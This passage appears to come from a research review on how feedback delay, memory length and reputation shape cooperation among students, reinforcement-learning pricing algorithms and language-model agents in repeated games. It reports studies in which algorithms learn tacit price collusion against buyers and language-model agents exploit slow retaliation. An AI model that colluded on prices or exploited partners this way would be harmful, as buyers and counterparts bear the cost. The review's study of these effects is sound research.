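The predicted peak appeared, but it was small compared with the effect of chat, which nearly tripled cooperation at every speed, including the two where collusion was not an equilibrium. Chat must therefore have done more than help players agree on an equilibrium. Players who exchanged promises cooperated for longer, even though nothing enforced the promises.

The chats also suggest that students understood the problem of noise. At the fastest speed, where false alarms are the main danger, students discussed being lenient after a low price in 18.5 per cent of chats, compared with 4.8 per cent at the slowest. One player wrote, "If you get a loss its the shock not me". Threats were about twice as common at the fastest speed as at the others. At the fast and middle speeds, pairs who discussed leniency kept up their initial cooperation for longer.

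### Showing people more of the past

Feedback can also differ in how far back it reaches. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, varied this with 368 students at Beijing Normal University. The students played 150 rounds in groups of eight, with a random, anonymous partner each round. Before each choice, the screen showed what both partners had done in their most recent encounters with each other. The number of encounters shown ranged from zero to four, depending on the group.

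Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent with no history but ended above 50 per cent with any amount of history. It peaked at around 60 per cent with two past encounters and was significantly lower with four.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer run of mutual cooperation made players less likely to betray a partner. In their fitted model, a player who sees only cooperation still defects 30 per cent of the time after one encounter, 9 per cent after two and about 1 per cent after four, so most of this benefit comes early. But past defections influenced players more than past cooperation did, and this imbalance had a larger effect when the history was longer. If half of the partner's visible choices were defections, the model predicts an 80 per cent chance of cooperation when two encounters are shown and 76 per cent when four are shown. Pairs with longer histories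 also found it harder to escape from mutual defection.

The model was built to fit these data, so its fit is weak support for the explanation. The experiment varied only what players saw of their own past dealings with a partner, so it doesn't show that a marketplace should delete old reviews. Even the longest history produced far more cooperation than no history.

### What carries over to AI agents

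Some of these findings depend more on the game than on who plays it. A merchant has less to gain from exaggerating if its rival will quickly discover the exaggeration and respond, whether the rival is run by a person or a program. Two agents from different developers may also have no more reason than two students to expect each other to play the strategy that makes delayed signals useful.

The results on reaction speed carry over less well to automated merchants. The students needed several periods to respond, so even those with live signals were in effect reacting to small batches. An automated merchant could react to every signal, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that collusion can collapse under those conditions. Slowing a game from one human pace to another reveals little about what happens when players react that fast.

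People also arrive with habits. In Evdokimov and Rahman's unpaid practice matches, students cooperated about 65 per cent of the time in every condition. Those who exchanged plans promised to cooperate 63 per cent of the time on average and did so 69 per cent of the time. Friedman and Oprea saw players defect very briefly and attributed this to mistakes or boredom. A simple reinforcement learner starts with none of this. A language model may have absorbed some of it from human writing, but only experiments on the models can show whether a longer history makes them less cooperative too.

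The students also had little time to learn. In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, they played fewer than ten matches each on average, while a learning program can play millions. Cooperation showed no significant trend from one match to the next, but that estimate pools all five conditions, so it doesn't rule out that students with delayed signals would eventually have caught up.

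## Simulations of reinforcement learners: update timing, memory and reputation

Many simulations of reinforcement learners are about prices. Suppose our two merchants now describe their jackets honestly and compete on price instead. They "cooperate" by both charging a high price, which is collusion against their buyers. A change in feedback that destroys cooperation in these pricing games is therefore good for buyers.

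### How a table of numbers can learn to punish

A Q-learning firm keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price it could charge. In the standard version, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 states and 3,375 cells. Each cell estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the best-looking price in every later period. After each period, the firm updates only the cell it has just used:

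new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest estimate in the new state)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. In most simulations, the firm experiments with other prices at random, but does so less and less often until it stops.

In the standard market, each product costs 1 to make. Its demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone and each earns 0.22 per period. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns 0.34. A firm that undercuts a rival at that price does best by charging about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 for one period. With a discount factor of 0.95, its options are worth:

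| What the firm does | Total value |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the monopoly price | 6.75 |
| Undercuts once, and the rival does not react | 6.82 |
| Undercuts once, both charge the competitive price for one period, then both return to the monopoly price | 6.72 |

A single period of punishment is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. An algorithm can learn to punish because its state includes past prices. The high price can have the highest estimate in its table's row for "we both charged 1.92", while a low price has the highest in the row for "I charged 1.92 and my rival charged 1.66". A memoryless learner has only one row, so it can't punish a price cut this way.

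*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that pairs of Q-learners with this kind of memory consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. After a price cut, the algorithms went through a limited period of punishment and then gradually returned to high prices. The results were similar with more firms, with unequal costs or demand, and with several kinds of uncertainty.

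Later work has questioned whether the punishment keeps prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced both the high prices and the reaction to a price cut, then tested the trained algorithms with learning switched off. They concluded that the learned responses deter only a price cut that no profit-maximising firm would choose. Other cuts would have been profitable, but the algorithms never tried them. If so, the algorithms settle on high prices that are not an equilibrium, and a rival that experimented more could bring those prices down.

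### When firms update at different times

In these simulations, both firms usually change their prices at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead gives each algorithm its own random clock. When one firm's clock triggers an update to its price and table, the other firm updates too with probability q. The firms always update together when q is 1 and independently when q is 0.

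The effect depended on what each algorithm could see.

| What the algorithm sees | Firms always update together | Independent clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about past prices | Collusion, if it experiments little | Close to competitive |
| The rival's average price since its own last update | Collusion with punishment | Little collusion and hardly any punishment |
| The rival's current price | Collusion with punishment | Strong collusion with punishment |

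The memoryless algorithms colluded through a cycle. When both charged a low price, their estimates of its value fell until both switched to a high price at about the same time, which made the high price profitable for both. Eventually one experimented with a low price, found it profitable, and the cycle began again. When the firms update at independent times, a firm that switches to a high price finds its rival still charging a low one, so it earns little and switches back. Conjeaud and colleagues checked this by having two such learners update simultaneously 100,000 times, then making their update times independent. The learners did not return to joint high prices and ended up charging low prices most of the time.

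For the two kinds of algorithm that track prices, run lengths were adjusted so that every algorithm made about a million updates whatever the value of q, so the lower collusion with independent clocks is not just a result of fewer updates. But independent clocks also make the average price less accurate. When both firms update together, the rival's price stays fixed between updates, so its average equals its actual price. With independent clocks, the average may combine several prices, and a deep but brief cut can look like a shallow one. Algorithms that saw the current price kept colluding under the same random timing, which suggests that the inaccurate average caused most of the fall in collusion. The evidence comes from only ten runs at each level of synchrony.

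This is consistent with the theory that pooling can help cooperation when signals are noisy, because the prices here are already accurate and averaging them only removes information. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish averages over time instead of competitors' current prices. They also see their results as an argument against rules that make petrol stations change prices at the same time.

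Random timing can also help firms collude if it limits when they can change their pricing rules but not how quickly those rules react to prices. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which each seller's rule responds almost instantly to the other's price, but the seller can replace the rule only at random times. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B can adopt a rule that matches whatever A charges. When A next gets a chance to change its rule, it does best to adopt one that starts at the monopoly price and then matches B. A can rely on B to keep matching because B can't change its rule for a while.

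Lamba and Zhuk prove that both sellers earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium in which their choices depend only on the rules currently in force. But the sellers in their model plan ahead and can work out each other's rules with almost no effort. The Q-learners have to discover everything by trial and error, and updating slowly delays both their reactions and their learning.

### High prices that should eventually fall

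Memoryless learners sometimes keep prices high for a long time, even though they can't threaten each other. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study this in markets where the cheaper firm wins all the customers and the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge the lowest price. Two learners that never experiment with other prices can stay at any shared price forever. Xu and Zhao prove that if both keep experimenting, even very rarely, only the competitive outcome remains likely in the long run.

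Reaching it can take an extremely long time, because the update rule makes some bad prices look good. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and both firms charge 1, so each earns 0.5 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, those earnings are worth 10 in total. One firm then tries a price of 0.1, wins every customer and earns 0.1. Charging 0.1 for ever would be worth only 2, but the update moves the firm's estimate for that price towards 0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.6, because the formula assumes the firm will return to its best price next period.

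These inflated estimates interrupt price wars. The firms undercut each other until one of them reaches a price that earns far less than it estimated. The estimate falls, both firms jump back to higher prices, and another round of undercutting begins. Each round lowers some of the inflated estimates, but random experiments with unprofitably low prices raise them again.

Xu and Zhao approximate this as a random walk towards the competitive outcome. If each experiment has a 30 per cent chance of moving the firms one step closer and a 20 per cent chance of moving them one step back, their formula gives an average of about 180 experiments to cover 20 steps and 380 to cover 40. If the two chances are reversed, the averages rise to about 99,500 and 332 million. A higher discount factor lengthens the walk and makes backward steps more likely. In their simulations, the time to reach the competitive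 outcome grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose.

In this model, more patient learners end up in the same place but take longer to get there. The delay could easily outlast a real market. It can become permanent if the developer gradually switches off experimentation, because the firms may then get stuck at a high price. A simulation that stops at that point can't show whether the high price was an equilibrium or a long temporary phase. Meylahn and Schäfer note that studies of algorithmic collusion usually measure it once learning has effectively ceased, and argue that the harm from collusion also depends on whether it survives continued noise in the learning process.

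The result seems to conflict with *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, in which memoryless learners spend much of the long run cooperating. To simplify the problem, the earlier theory lets the learning rate shrink towards zero, while Xu and Zhao keep it fixed and let experiments become very rare. In their simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with a learning rate of 0.005, the learners eventually reached mutual defection even when defecting against a cooperator earned only 7 per cent more than cooperating. The same kind of algorithm can therefore behave differently in the long run, depending on how its settings change.

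More informative feedback removes the problem. If a firm calculates after each period what every price would have earned against its rival's actual price, it can update every cell in its table. Xu and Zhao prove that two learners that do this always reach the competitive outcome in these markets, even without experimenting. Learners that update only the cell for the price they charged can get stuck at any price. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the extra information alone determines whether learning can stop at a high price.

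### Faster collusion

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took around a million periods to settle, or 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a more modern method that uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. A result at a price of 1.66 also changes the estimate for 1.65, whereas Q-learning's table stores a separate estimate for each price. The method also learns where to experiment more.

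Two of these algorithms reached collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly changes. Across 100 runs, their final profits averaged about 30 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent.

Frick then switched learning off and made each firm undercut its rival once. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of these tests. In the others it was profitable, though usually by only hundredths of a per cent or less. The unprofitable share had been 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so this measure alone doesn't show that the algorithms had learned to punish. Stronger evidence is that when the cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period, and both firms then gradually raised their prices again.

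Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common training method, produced profits more than 80 per cent of the way to the monopoly level in only about 5,000 periods. But it charged high prices whatever the rival did. A rival could exploit this, so a faster learner can reach high prices sooner without reaching an equilibrium.

### Learning what a good reputation is

In the pricing games, each algorithm deals with one rival whose prices it can usually see. Agents in larger groups may need to learn about a partner from other agents. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COOPER, a method for agents that have to learn both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements.

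In the main experiment, ten agents meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to give up 0.3 so that its partner gains 0.5. Every agent keeps its own score between −1 and 1 for each of the others and shares its scores with its neighbours in a fixed network. One part of the program combines the neighbours' scores, another adjusts the partner's score using their last two encounters, and a third chooses whether to help. When all the agents learn together, training uses only the game's payoffs and a standard term that encourages experimentation. A good reputation adds nothing to an agent's payoff directly, so it benefits the agent only if it leads others to help.

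With ten agents on a network that had a few well-connected hubs, COOPER reached a cooperation rate of 73 per cent. PPO agents with the same information but no special mechanism for reputation did worse on every network that Song and colleagues tested. PPO agents ended up defecting even in an easier game, where helping reduced the helper's payoff by only 0.1 and everyone could gossip with everyone else, so the information alone was not enough for cooperation.

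The main comparison method with reputations, LR2, does put reputation into the reward. It multiplies each payoff by a factor that rises from 0.5 for a neutral reputation to 1 for a perfect one. A better reputation therefore makes losses larger too, so an agent that helps a defector in the main game loses 0.3 if its reputation is perfect but only 0.15 if it is neutral. COOPER outperformed LR2 as well.

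Song and colleagues also changed the conditions under which COOPER's agents learned:

| Change to the main experiment | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| Agents can manipulate their gossip | 47% |
| All scores start at −1 | 56% |
| All scores start at 1 | 38% |

Song and colleagues suggest that gossip travels too slowly in larger groups. News passes through about 1.6 links on average to get from one agent to another in the group of ten, but about 3 in the group of 60. They compared all three groups after the same number of training steps, so the larger groups may only have needed more time to learn. If those groups had finished learning, this would be a clear case of slower reputational feedback reducing cooperation. The effect of the starting scores is more suggestive, because the group's size and payoffs stayed the same. Initial reputations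 may help determine which of several stable behaviours the agents settle into, although those runs might have converged on the same behaviour with more training.

Agents can learn reputations that are very different from human ones. When all agents could gossip with each other, they tended to refuse partners they had just helped and help partners they had just refused. In Song and colleagues' simplified account, helping a partner lowers the helper's opinion of that partner by about 1, while refusing raises it by about 1. Two agents that start with neutral opinions therefore both help, then both refuse, then both help again, each earning 0.2 every two rounds.

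Song and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium because an agent gains nothing by refusing once out of turn and then following the rule again. But under this simplified rule, each agent's next move depends only on its own last move, not its partner's, so an agent that always refused would earn 0.5 every two rounds instead of 0.2. The alternation looks more like a habit the agents learned together than a deterrent to cheating.

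COOPER can also learn to build a reputation among agents that follow fixed rules. In one test, a single COOPER agent joined a group whose members defected unless a partner's reputation score was above 0.5. It learned to cooperate until its score passed that threshold, and the others then cooperated with it. When it was at the hub of the network, its good opinion of them also spread, and they began to cooperate with each other. The agent learned to seek a good reputation even though the benefit was delayed and indirect. For these tests, Song and colleagues added a training term that drew the agent's judgements towards its neighbours' average, but its reward still did not include reputation.

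### How far opinions travel

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, varied how far opinions spread while keeping the rules for forming them fixed. In the first environment, 15 agents play a prisoner's dilemma at tables of five, with new tables every round. An agent earns 2 if everyone cooperates, 3 if it alone defects, 1 if everyone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. Observers approve of cooperation and disapprove of defection against a cooperator. They make no judgement when both sides defect, so they don't penalise some of the defections that caused problems for image scoring.

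Agents without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, whether opinions spread locally or to the whole group. However, Wu and Silva also added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, directly to its reward in every round. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates then receives 2 + 1 = 3 per round and one that always defects receives 3 − 1 = 2, so cooperation brings the higher reward even if other agents never treat defectors differently.

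The design may also explain why the reach of gossip made so little difference to cooperation. Wu and Silva based the reputation part of the reward on the whole group's average opinion of an agent, however far gossip could travel. Limiting gossip therefore restricted what agents knew about each other, but not whose opinions counted towards their rewards. Wu and Silva suggest another reason: each agent meets four others every round and soon has first-hand experience of most of the group.

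The reach of gossip mattered more in the second environment, Harvest. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby and stop growing where none are left. Agents can temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. Observers disapprove of agents that eat one of the last two apples in view, and approve of those that leave such apples alone. They also disapprove of anyone who attacks an agent in good standing.

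Without reputations, the average agent's harvest peaked at about 67 apples per episode during training, then fell to around 50 as the agents learned to strip the field. With reputations, it rose above 110 at every gossip radius. These figures count only apples, not the reputation bonus, but the bonus did reward the agents for restraint.

When opinions reached everyone, the harvest was largest and agents were best at aiming the beam at those with bad reputations, but the apples were shared less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that once everyone knows an agent's bad reputation, the others may attack it repeatedly and leave it little chance to recover. Local gossip preserved most of the gains in sustainability without this loss of equality.

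Wu and Silva keep the weight of the reputation bonus fixed when they compare gossip radii, so these comparisons show the effect of spreading information more clearly than the comparison with no reputation at all. A further experiment could fully separate the effect of information from that of the bonus by showing agents the same opinions but removing the bonus. Any remaining increase in cooperation would have to come from how the agents treated each other.

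## Language-model agents in repeated games: delay and length of memory

The learners in those simulations changed a little after every game. In the experiments below, the language models' weights stayed fixed, and agents could respond only to the record of play in their prompts. Agents carried nothing they learned from one match to the next, so their behaviour could settle only within a match.

### Moves that take effect late

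Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of agents, using either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Every second, each agent chose to cooperate or defect. Each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5. Each choice took effect, and became visible to the other agent, after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The prompt mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it, and the only goal it gave each agent was to maximise its own reward.

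Here each action takes effect after a delay, and the other agent sees it as soon as it does. Retaliation is still as slow as it would be with a feedback lag, because the response also takes the full delay to take effect. Until then, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 2 extra points a second, which adds up to 10 points with a 5-second delay and 40 with a 20-second delay. Once both agents are defecting, it earns 2 points a second less than it would under mutual cooperation. With a 20-second delay, the earliest possible defection takes effect at second 20 and retaliation at second 40, which leaves just enough time for these losses to cancel the gain. Any later defection leaves the defector ahead. Based on incentives alone, we would expect cooperation to keep falling as the delay grows.

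With both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. The time both agents spent defecting hardly changed, so most of the change in cooperation was matched by a change in how long one agent exploited the other.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Slow retaliation makes defection tempting. In one match with a 5-second delay, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its partner was patient, and defected. But a long delay also spaces out retaliation, which leaves more time for cooperation because these agents usually went back to cooperating soon after a defection. If each defection lasted two seconds and provoked another from the other side after the delay, defections would take up 40 per cent of the time with a 5-second delay, but only 10 per cent with a 20-second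 one.

Nishimoto and colleagues built a simple model to check this account. An agent copies its partner's last visible move with probability p. Otherwise, it defects with probability α times the delay in seconds. The model largely reproduced the dip and recovery with p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2.

### A recovery that may not last

The same model predicts no recovery in a long enough match. The table shows how often both agents would cooperate if p is 0.9, α is 0.1, each agent makes a new draw every second, and both start by cooperating.

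| Delay | Last 20 seconds of a 60-second match | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 47% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 39% | 0% |
| 15 seconds | 56% | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 66% | 0% |

At delays of 10 seconds or longer, α times the delay is at least 1, so every move that isn't a copy is a defection. An agent's chance of cooperating then falls by a tenth with each delay that passes. Cooperation is higher with a 20-second delay than with a 10-second one because it has had less time to fall. In the last 20 seconds of the match, it has fallen only twice with the 20-second delay, compared with four or five times with the 10-second one. The high cooperation without delay is also built in, since α times zero is zero.

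The language-model agents also had too little time to retaliate repeatedly. Nishimoto and colleagues measured only the last 20 seconds of each match, to give behaviour time to stabilise. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at second 20, retaliation at second 40 and counter-retaliation at second 60, when the match is over. Counter-retaliation therefore could not have taken effect during a match, however the agents were inclined to behave.

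Memory is another possible cause. The prompt listed only the changes of move from the previous 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, a brief defection would disappear from that list five seconds before retaliation for it could take effect. The defector would have no record linking the punishment to its own defection. With delays of up to 10 seconds, both events fit on the list. The memory limit therefore starts to matter at about the delays where cooperation recovered.

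The experiment was also small, with ten matches per delay. Every agent was given the same personality, with agreeableness and neuroticism set to their highest levels and conscientiousness to its lowest. Nishimoto and colleagues say the agents returned to cooperation quickly because they were highly agreeable, so less agreeable agents might not show the same pattern. A better test would make both the match and the memory many times longer than the delay.

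The initial fall in cooperation is more convincing. With a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, a 60-second match still has time for several exchanges, and the agents' memory covers them. The students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment also cooperated less when they could only react slowly.

### More history, less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80, without changing the timing. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. Agents were told in the prompt that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, that they should maximise their long-run total, and that their choices could influence the other players later. All seven models were open-weight and most were small, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

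They played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma, which paid 200 each for joint cooperation, 100 each for joint defection and 300 to a lone defector;
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to put a point into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally;
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, both receive the lower claim, and whoever made it takes a further 2 points from the other;
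- a trust game, in which joint cooperation pays 10 each and joint defection 4 each.

Theory gives no reason to expect a longer history to reduce cooperation here. Agents see the visible rounds without error, and they need only one round of memory to play grim trigger. In this prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger sustains cooperation whenever the discount factor is at least 1/2, and the stated factor is 0.99.

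Showing models two past rounds instead of none raised cooperation in all 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues classify cooperation as declining beyond two rounds in 18 of the 28. The table gives some examples.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
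| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

The 18 combinations differed widely. When the history grew from 2 rounds to 80, cooperation fell by 85 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game but by only 3 for Mistral-7B. The other ten combinations stayed near full cooperation. The effect of a long history depended on the game as well as the model, since GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in one game and hardly at all in another. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less with 80 rounds of history than with none, which never happened with Ma and colleagues' students.

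Liu and colleagues suggest that the trouble starts with an occasional defection. The models choose with some randomness, so even cooperative agents will sometimes defect. The other agent retaliates, and both defections stay in the prompt until they drop out of the visible history. If each of two agents defected by chance in 1 per cent of rounds, a two-round history would contain no defections 96 per cent of the time, and an 80-round history only 20 per cent. A merchant agent with a long memory would therefore often see a past defection by its rival.

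Results from groups with unequal memories partly support this. In one version of the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw 2 rounds played with two copies that saw 80. The agent with the shorter memory contributed 38 per cent of the time, while the other two contributed 5 per cent. But long memories did not always lower a group's contributions. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout agents contributed about 90 per cent of the time, more than groups in which everyone saw 2 rounds or everyone saw 80.

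### What the follow-up tests rule out

A longer history makes a longer prompt, and models might handle long prompts badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. With only two real rounds left, cooperation rose from 7 to 97 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, from 10 to 84 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, and from 3 to 36 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt was as long as before, so its length alone can't explain the decline in cooperation.

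The invented rounds raised cooperation by adding cooperative history as well as by removing bad history. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only 51 per cent of the time when it saw only two real rounds, and adding 78 invented cooperative rounds nearly doubled that. A long memory can therefore support cooperation if the rounds in it are cooperative. The effect faded as more of the history was real, and with 40 real rounds Llama-4-Scout's cooperation was back down to 12 per cent.

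The next test removed the written reasoning that agents normally produced before choosing, which had given them an opportunity to list old grievances. When the prompt asked for the action alone, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game with 80 rounds of history, compared with 7 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. This was the largest gap between the two conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell by 71.5 percentage points between 2 and 80 rounds of history, with or without written reasoning. In the public goods game with the longest history, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53 per cent of the time when it reasoned in writing and never when it didn't. Written reasoning makes the decline worse in some cases, but the decline can happen without it.

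Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. As the history grew, defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common, while cooperative words became rarer. Combinations that kept cooperating also used more language about the future. That language could cause cooperation or just describe it. To test this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game that another language model had rated highly for attention to the future. With 80 rounds of history, the fine-tuned model's cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 in the trust game and from 17 to 96 in the traveller's dilemma.

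The retrained model had never seen the other games, and the cooperative action had a different label in some of them, so it had not just memorised which option to pick. But it may have learned to cooperate regardless of the situation rather than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues did not select examples by the action chosen, yet 98 per cent of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation. Pairing the retrained model with an agent that always defects would help to show which it had learned, because a model that thinks ahead should eventually stop cooperating.

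These tests show that the content of the history matters and that the decline isn't inevitable, but not where play would settle in a much longer match. The reported rates are averages over whole runs, including the first 80 rounds, when the longest history was still filling up.

### How long the agents expect to play

The stated length of a game can also change how agents play it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents based on Gemini Pro in two games, bidding for a shared resource and choosing how much to produce. When the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, repeated play led to the one-round equilibrium. When it asked for the highest total over several rounds, agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play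 was unstable and seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term behaviour, in a way that depended heavily on the model.

A longer horizon alone did not produce reliable cooperation. In the bidding game, agents reached the best joint outcome with a ten-round prompt that also explained how everyone would gain from lower bids. That prompt recommended signalling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing exploitation, so it nearly told the agents what to do.

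A known final round reduced cooperation again. In the production game, two agents maximised their combined profit by producing 3.75 units each, while the one-round equilibrium was 5 each. In one match, they started at 5 and gradually cut output to 3.75 by the fifth round. As the end approached, one agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5.

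When agents don't know which round is the last, they have no obvious point at which to start defecting. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, ran a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players could exchange promises, without telling the seven models how long it would last. Cooperation was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in the last five. The games and models differ from those of Yao and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would run the same game both with the number of rounds stated and with it hidden.

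The first release of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper contained a measurement error. Some models used up their 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 78 per cent of the moves by one model, Kimi K2, and made overall cooperation appear to fall to 76 per cent. The same error could affect experiments on memory if a longer history makes models reason for longer. Liu and colleagues allowed 2,000 tokens and asked for no more than 500 words of reasoning, which reduces the risk.

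### A theorem about where reasoning agents end up

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which agents must approach an equilibrium without any training for the game. Each agent starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, meaning its full rule for what to do after any history. It updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The main conditions are:

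- the game continues indefinitely, and agents see every action after each round;
- no agent's initial beliefs rule out anything that can actually happen;
- each agent's choices eventually become close to the best response to its beliefs, taking future payoffs into account.

The theorem also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. If its conditions hold, from some round onwards play almost surely stays as close as we like to that of an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game.

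Language models choose partly at random, so they won't always pick the best response. Kang therefore models an agent that draws one guess about its partner's strategy from its beliefs and responds optimally to that guess. As a share of the range of possible payoffs, the loss from doing this is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one strategy and gives 10 per cent to another loses at most 18 per cent of that range. At 99 per cent sure, it loses at most 2 per cent. If experience keeps narrowing the agent's beliefs, the loss shrinks towards zero.

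Kang proves that if agents predict each other's next move and choose the best reply for that round alone, they instead approach an equilibrium of the single-round game. For our two merchants, that means both exaggerate. Yao and colleagues' agents behaved in line with this when their prompt mentioned only the current round.

For agents that do look ahead, the theorem does not determine how long they take to reach an equilibrium or which one they reach. The folk theorems do not determine which one either. Both the near-perfect cooperation and the near-total defection that Liu and colleagues observed could be consistent with the theorem, and the amount of visible history could influence which of the two a pair of agents reaches.

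None of these experiments meets all the conditions. Nishimoto and colleagues' matches ended after a minute, and agents saw actions late and soon lost the record of them. Liu and colleagues came closer, with a stated 99 per cent chance of continuing, but their agents could see only two rounds, so they couldn't keep building up evidence about their partners. Yao and colleagues used matches with a known end, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun stopped after 15 rounds. There is also reason to doubt the third condition, because Yao and colleagues' agents behaved erratically in groups of more than two when they saw only the sum of everyone's actions, even though that sum was all they needed to work out their payoffs.

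Kang also ran simulations designed to fit the theory. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. Kang reports that the results matched the predictions: cooperative equilibria survived when agents planned ahead and generally failed when they considered only the next move. In the planning version, however, the model only had to identify its partner's strategy from a short menu. Software then simulated the possible replies and picked the one with the highest payoff. The simulations were therefore built to meet the third condition, which a model choosing its own moves may not meet.

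## Language-model agents with records and gossip

Agents that meet a new partner every round have to rely on a record or gossip. Three experiments gave language models this kind of information, and cooperation ranged from very low to almost complete.

### Reputation compared with three alternatives

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game, with instructions in every prompt to maximise their own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0.

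When the models played a game only once, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The four mechanisms worked as follows:

- Under repetition, an agent kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, it met a random partner each round and saw what had happened in that partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, it also saw the histories of the partner's earlier partners.
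- Under mediation, players could hand their move to a program with a published rule, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does.
- Under contracts, players could agree to payments that depended on their actions, such as a fee that a defector pays to the other player.

For the first two, the prompt stated an 80 per cent chance that each round would be followed by another. For the last two, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them.

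The table converts average payoffs to a scale on which 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
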